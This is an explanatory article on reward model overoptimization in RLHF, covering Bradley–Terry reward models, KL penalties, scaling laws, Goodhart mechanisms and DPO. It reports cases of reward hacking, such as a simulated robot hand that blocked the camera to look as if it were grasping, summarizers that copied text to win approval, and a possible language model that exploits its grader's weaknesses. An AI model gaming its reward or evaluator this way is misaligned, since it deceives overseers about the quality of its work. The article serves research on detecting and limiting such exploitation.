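# Reward model overoptimization in RLHF

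## How language models are trained on learned rewards, and the first signs of exploitation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well on the second model. Developers use RLHF for tasks where a person can recognize a good answer but nobody can write down a formula for one. These tasks include summarizing a forum post and most of what people ask of a chatbot.

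The second model, the reward model, is a predictor that makes mistakes. A language model trained hard enough to raise the predicted score ends up producing responses that score highly because of those mistakes, so the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization. Developers can easily miss it because they mostly watch the score, which is easier to get than human judgments. It also affects how much RLHF can help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

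### The training procedure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Reddit posts. They started from language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and fine-tuned them on summaries that the posts' authors had written. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

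The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a labeler reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people give comparisons much more consistently than scores out of ten. Comparisons are still noisy. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 of them, and their labelers agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

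Next comes the reward model. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into scores, links those numbers to the labelers' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

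Christiano and colleagues explain it through the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

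$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The average runs over the comparisons in the dataset and nothing else. For a kind of response that no labeler ever saw, the loss puts no direct constraint on the score.

The last step is reinforcement learning. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that did well. The quantity it raises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

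$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, and τ, the KL coefficient, sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

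The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. At 1 nat, a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. At 10 nats, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty preserves ordinary language whatever the reward favors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports, for example, that a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty during an overnight run. The two reversals left the pull towards natural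 language intact. The model wrote coherent text, but all of it was sexually explicit because the instructions had told labelers to rate such text very low.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The result behaves like a mildly optimized policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64.

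The procedure works. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times the size, trained only with supervised learning, 43% of the time.

### Early cases of exploitation

The first reports came from simulated robots and video games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Christiano and colleagues themselves describe training an agent to play the table-tennis game Pong with a reward model that had learned only from comparisons gathered at the start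 of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, deliberately tested for such behavior. They took reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Human error is unlikely to explain these failures, because in most of the experiments the "labeler" was a program that compared clips by the real game score. When the researchers kept collecting feedback during training, the exploits appeared in the clips, the labeler ranked them lower, and any damage was temporary.

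Ziegler and colleagues trained language models to summarize text using 60,000 human comparisons. The resulting models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Labelers had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The models that copied most were also the most accurate, so copying was arguably a sensible solution to the task as set. Still, the researchers did not believe the summaries were better than the human ones. They suspected that labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labelers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

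These cases involve two faults that need different remedies. In the Atari games, the reward model predicted correct feedback poorly, and more feedback on the agent's new behavior fixed it. With the robot hand and the copied summaries, the people giving feedback approved of the wrong behavior. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because even a reward model that predicted those people's judgments perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

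### The summarization experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues responded to the copying episode by working much more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Labelers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. With better labels, the researchers could ask how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores became unreliable.

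For this they used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on roughly 47,000 comparisons, and optimized a range of policies against it with different KL coefficients. A smaller coefficient, τ, lets the policy drift further from the reference policy. In their runs, τ = 0.10 produced a policy 3.8 nats from the reference policy, and τ = 0.05 produced one 19 nats away. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries, and the researchers compared the labelers' judgments with the preference rates that the reward model predicted.

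Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' approval fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so people tended to prefer summaries from policies it scored lower.

The paper's appendix includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the initial policy. The summaries are at most 48 tokens long, so that is more than 5 nats per token. In one post, a 28-year-old man "would like to learn how to do gymnastics", according to the reference summary. The overoptimized version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea to change the situation, "pls". The rough gist survives, but nearly every sample has the same structure, down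 to the misspelling. A landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and somebody out of work "stubbornly postponees" the search for a job. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this collapse onto one way of answering, but it no longer did so at this distance from the initial policy.

One part of the template, the plea for help at the end, plausibly comes from the training data. About two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, and many of those ask for advice. The researchers tested a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. About two thirds of the time, it scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The pleas in the overoptimized samples look like an extreme form of the same bias.

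Metrics that aren't learned can be overoptimized too. The researchers ran a similar test on ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Using best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, they found that summary quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they optimized for ROUGE than when they optimized for the reward models. ROUGE also became worse at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on output from supervised models but 50% of the time, no better than chance, on output from RLHF models. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70% to 62%. That drop calls for some caution, because the RLHF summaries were harder for everyone to tell apart and the labelers' agreement with one another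 fell by about as much.

The experiment covers one task and one reward model, and every point on its curve required human labor. To avoid this labor, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later replaced the labelers with a large reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and traced the rise and fall in far more detail.

### Overoptimization, overfitting and reward hacking

Overoptimization is the stage of training, past the peak in true quality, where successive policies earn more proxy reward but have lower true quality. The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which training increases. True quality is the score by whatever standard an experiment treats as the truth, such as labelers' verdicts or a "gold" reward model that stands in for them. Gao and colleagues use the word in the same way, for optimization that "eventually hinders the true objective". A gap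 between the two scores is not overoptimization by itself, since true quality can lag behind the proxy and still be rising.

Overoptimization is often called overfitting, and Stiennon and colleagues write that optimization against the reward model "eventually overfits", but the two terms are worth distinguishing. A reward model overfits when it matches its training comparisons better than fresh comparisons of the same kind, which a held-out test set reveals before any reinforcement learning begins. Overoptimization can occur even when the reward model does well on that test, because the policy moves on to responses unlike any in the test set. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as the special case of overoptimization in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample.

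Reward hacking covers any system that earns high reward without doing what its designers wanted, whether or not the reward came from a learned model. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that ignored the track and spun in circles collecting bonus items, which earned it high reward under a function a programmer had written by hand. Gao and colleagues therefore class overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking.

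Under some formal definitions, overoptimization does not always count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing that proxy yields lower true reward than the base policy had. Suppose true quality starts at 0 under the base policy, rises to 1.0 during optimization, and then falls to 0.6. The final policy is overoptimized, since stopping earlier would have given a better one, but it would count as reward hacking under this definition only if quality fell below 0.

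### Goodhart's law

Economists knew the general pattern long before machine learning researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

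Goodhart's law predicts that proxies fail but doesn't specify how. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes briefly. Gao and colleagues worked out what these mechanisms would mean for reward models.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Let the proxy score be the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is then

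$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When best-of-n sampling uses a reward model with random errors, the winning response scores highest partly because it is good and partly because its error raises its score. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score comes from error. Under these assumptions, true quality still rises whenever the proxy score does, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that well-behaved noise alone cannot explain a fall in true quality as the proxy score rises.

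They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy into regions where the earlier relation between proxy and quality no longer holds. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses labelers compared. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy learns to write answers so long that this is no longer true. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the relation between proxy and quality can change suddenly.

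Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, good summaries of posts asking for advice usually include the question "What should I do?", so a reward model can learn to treat the question as a sign of quality. Adding it to the summary of a post that did not ask for advice does not improve the summary. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their measurements.

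Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. For example, a language model might infer how its grader scores text and write text that exploits the grader's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could do this, but they expected that later systems might, and warned that the trends they had measured could then stop holding.

### Hackable proxies

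One might hope to escape all this by choosing the proxy carefully. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimize no matter how the optimization proceeds. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

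A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy is an improvement under one and a loss under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A change that leaves the policy's value the same under either function does not make the pair hackable.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the owner rank these plans in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no two plans are ranked in opposite orders, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy is unhackable even though it omits the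 kitchen.

That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The second proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while the owner gives them 1 and 1.9, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and in a set with some volume, those frequencies can shift slightly in any direction. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under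 the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those sets have volume too.

The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies that are not mere copies of the true reward always exist. Language models sample their responses from a probability distribution, and training changes those probabilities in small steps, so the original, discouraging result is the relevant one for RLHF.

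The theorem still only describes what could happen. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even when they disagree only about a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward. Training would hardly ever find such a policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which uses a comparison to a base policy, as less strict. Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a learned reward is almost certainly hackable, and that developers who optimize one must limit either the policies that training can reach or the amount of optimization. The KL penalty is an attempt at such a limit, but the theorem doesn't indicate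 where to set it.

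## How true quality rises and then falls as optimization increases

To decide how much to limit optimization, a developer needs to know how far a policy can move from its starting point before its responses get worse. Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to estimate this roughly for one reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers, which let them plot the whole curve of quality against optimization for dozens of settings.

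### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold, reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, scored both with the gold model, and recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked its gold score. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

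One of their prompts is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

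The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, even though the gold model makes mistakes. It therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model that labels its training data, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to its square root. Two formulas fit the average gold scores:

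$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β governs the losses that eventually overtake them. Both coefficients take different values for each method and each reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying candidates on their data rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

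Suppose that best-of-n sampling has α = 1 and β = 0.25, coefficients invented here for easy arithmetic. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and is back at its starting level at d = 4. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, converts these distances into numbers of samples:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
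| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first 16 samples bring most of the benefit, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. At n = 1,000, the gold score is only 5% below its peak, a drop that could be mistaken for noise. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000. This test is more convincing because the earlier data covered so little of the decline.

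True quality declines more gradually under reinforcement learning. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats) and returns to its starting level at d ≈ 7.4 (55 nats).

### What KL divergence can and cannot measure

Researchers long treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling returns the better output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4 nats at n = 147 and keeps growing.

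The formula is nearly accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, so that the same response rarely appears twice. Long responses usually meet this condition. For example, a response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. One-word answers often don't, and the formula then overstates how far the policy has moved.

Even an exact KL value would not allow a fair comparison between optimizers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach peak true quality and to decline from it. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses that the starting policy produces, and its KL grows roughly as log n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

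Some of that movement is unrelated to reward. A policy that learned to open every response with a harmless but unusual greeting could move 5 nats while its proxy and gold scores stayed the same. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. KL is therefore useful for measuring optimization within one method, but less useful for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

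### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies could be optimized further before true quality fell. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant and β fell as the proxy grew. In the invented best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak quality and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16.

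More data also raised gold scores and reduced the decline, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't bring the improvement seen from a single pass over 8,000 different ones.

Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, even though a larger policy could plausibly find a proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. These results are only somewhat reassuring because they cover just two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

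### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues interpret α as a sign of regressional Goodhart, the loss to noise described earlier. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d while α is 1, a third of the apparent early gain is noise. They interpret β mainly as extremal Goodhart, the failure on unfamiliar responses. They did not test this interpretation separately.

Their argument that noise alone cannot cause the fall assumes normally distributed quality and independent errors that are either normal or confined to a narrow range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyzed best-of-n sampling under other kinds of error. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the score distribution. The outcome therefore depends on how good the very highest-scoring responses are, and a reward model's average accuracy is a poor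 measure of that.

Suppose that good answers have quality 1, bad ones have quality 0, and both are equally common. The reward model scores each answer as its quality plus a random error, and the answer with the highest score is chosen. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a score of 5 is 90 times as likely to be good as bad, and an answer with a score of 10 is about 13,000 times as likely, so sampling more answers keeps improving quality. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often, the ratio is 2.7 at both scores, and quality levels off. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, in which enormous errors are fairly common, the ratio drops from 1.5 at a score of 5 to 1.2 at a score of 10. The top answer out of a huge number then scores highest almost entirely because of its error, and quality falls back to that of an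 average answer.

So independent noise can make quality fall if its tails are heavy enough, but not below where it started. Quality can fall below that point only if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose the errors are normal again, but with a standard deviation of 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones. An answer with a score of 2 is then twice as likely to be good as bad, but one with a score of 5 is 65 times as likely to be bad as good. Modest selection therefore improves the answers, while heavy selection makes them worse than a random pick. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for problems with checkable answers, normally distributed scores can lead to reward hacking when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

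An imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee that true quality will rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so its error never harms best-of-n sampling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways true quality can change as n grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline.

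Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare on real responses. They tested reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt across five tasks, and the only failures were in code generation. They also used four reward models to score 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. No decline was statistically clear when the models were given both question and answer, but when one model was given only the answer, the share of correct selections peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

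These findings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' curves because the tests applied less optimization. By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 2.5 nats with 32 samples and 4.5 with 256, while the 2022 experiment went to 10. A problem confined to the top 0.01% of scores would rarely affect a choice among 256 responses. Declines were rare in these tests, which supports using best-of-n sampling at moderate n, but this doesn't show that quality would hold up if the same reward models were optimized much harder.

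### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Let K be the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ_R the standard deviation of true quality, which they take to be normally distributed. They prove that no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than

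$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data term comes from the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from one another, so a policy can do no better than pick the top response among those 2pM. The best of k draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ_R√(2 log k) above the mean. The KL term limits how reliably the policy can pick any particular response. It also explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where quality rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL.

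To test how the peak depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's best gold score with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results barely distinguish it from √(log M). With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits weakened slightly, to around 95%.

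Returns diminish quickly as the number of comparisons, M, grows. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%. The law also suggests increasing the KL budget in step with log M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

The law limits how much true quality can rise, but it doesn't explain why quality then falls. In the proofs, the proxy score of each response is the best possible estimate of its true quality given the comparisons. Any gain in expected proxy reward is therefore an equal gain in expected true reward, and a KL budget larger than the data can support adds nothing but does no harm. Real reward models also give high scores to some responses about which their data contain no evidence, and a policy gets worse if it uses the extra budget to favor those responses.

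### Direct alignment algorithms

Since the trouble starts with a learned reward model, one might hope to avoid it by not training one. Direct alignment algorithms adjust the policy on the preference data themselves, with no separate reward model and, in their standard form, no sampling from the policy during training. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023. It builds on the fact that the policy with the best balance of reward r and KL penalty has a known form:

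$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = τ log(π*/π_ref) + τ log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts the rest into the ordinary loss for training a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

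The policy thus contains an implicit reward model, and any error in that model is immediately an error in the policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of τ for each combination of model and method, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew under all three methods. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no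 decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the curve's exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the cause with a prompt that has only three possible responses. Labelers have compared the first two twice and disagreed, once preferring y₁ and once y₂. Nobody has labeled y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss on these data is

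$$-\log\sigma(\tau\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\tau\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, when the two labeled responses are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, but so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). The response y₃ doesn't appear in the loss, so the policy can produce it almost every time without increasing the loss, even if it is terrible. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave the policy the same freedom with a huge number of unlabeled responses.

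The example proves that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training will find it. Δ is already 0 at the reference policy, so gradient descent on both labels together would not change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences in a toy problem. The probability of both labeled sequences fell, and some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

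Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain how training can cause this drift. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss splits approximately into a term that favors the preferred response and a squared term that restrains the policy. On responses sampled from the current policy, the squared term would act like a KL penalty. But DPO uses a fixed dataset, and as the policy moves away from it, part of the squared term lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. That probability shifts to unlabeled responses.

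Experiments on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, reproduced the 2024 finding, with a gold reward model as the judge. With a weak penalty, DPO and most of its modified versions peaked after training on 30–40% of the data and then got worse.

Later work calls the joint fall in probability "likelihood displacement", and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a common symptom of overoptimization. It isn't always harmful. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only after their likelihood fell further.

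The decline is also harder to notice without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and either its training loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked pairs of responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against using the loss on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses. They also show that more data of the same kind may not be enough, because the theoretical guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy training might produce, not just a good one. To find the point where quality peaks, a developer has to generate responses during training and have them judged by people or by a measure more reliable than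 the loss.

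## Methods that limit exploitation of the reward model, and how well they work

Stopping training when true quality peaks requires a trustworthy measure of that quality, which developers often lack. They therefore use defences that work without one. Some keep the policy close to its starting point, some combine several reward models, and others change the reward or the data used to train the reward model.

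### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the standard defence. Gao and colleagues tested it by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with various KL coefficients. With a penalty, the gold score settled earlier in training. At any given KL divergence, however, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty achieved no more than stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that these findings could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also restrains the policy by limiting how far each update moves it from a recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

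How well a KL penalty limits exploitation depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

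Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Responses that exceed t then score 2t on average. A policy that gives them a total probability of 5/t raises its average reward by about 10, however large t is. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.26 nats at t = 100, 0.04 at t = 1,000, and 0.00007 at t = 1,000,000. With a large t, the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an extremely high score, so if those scores come from errors in the reward model, true quality barely changes.

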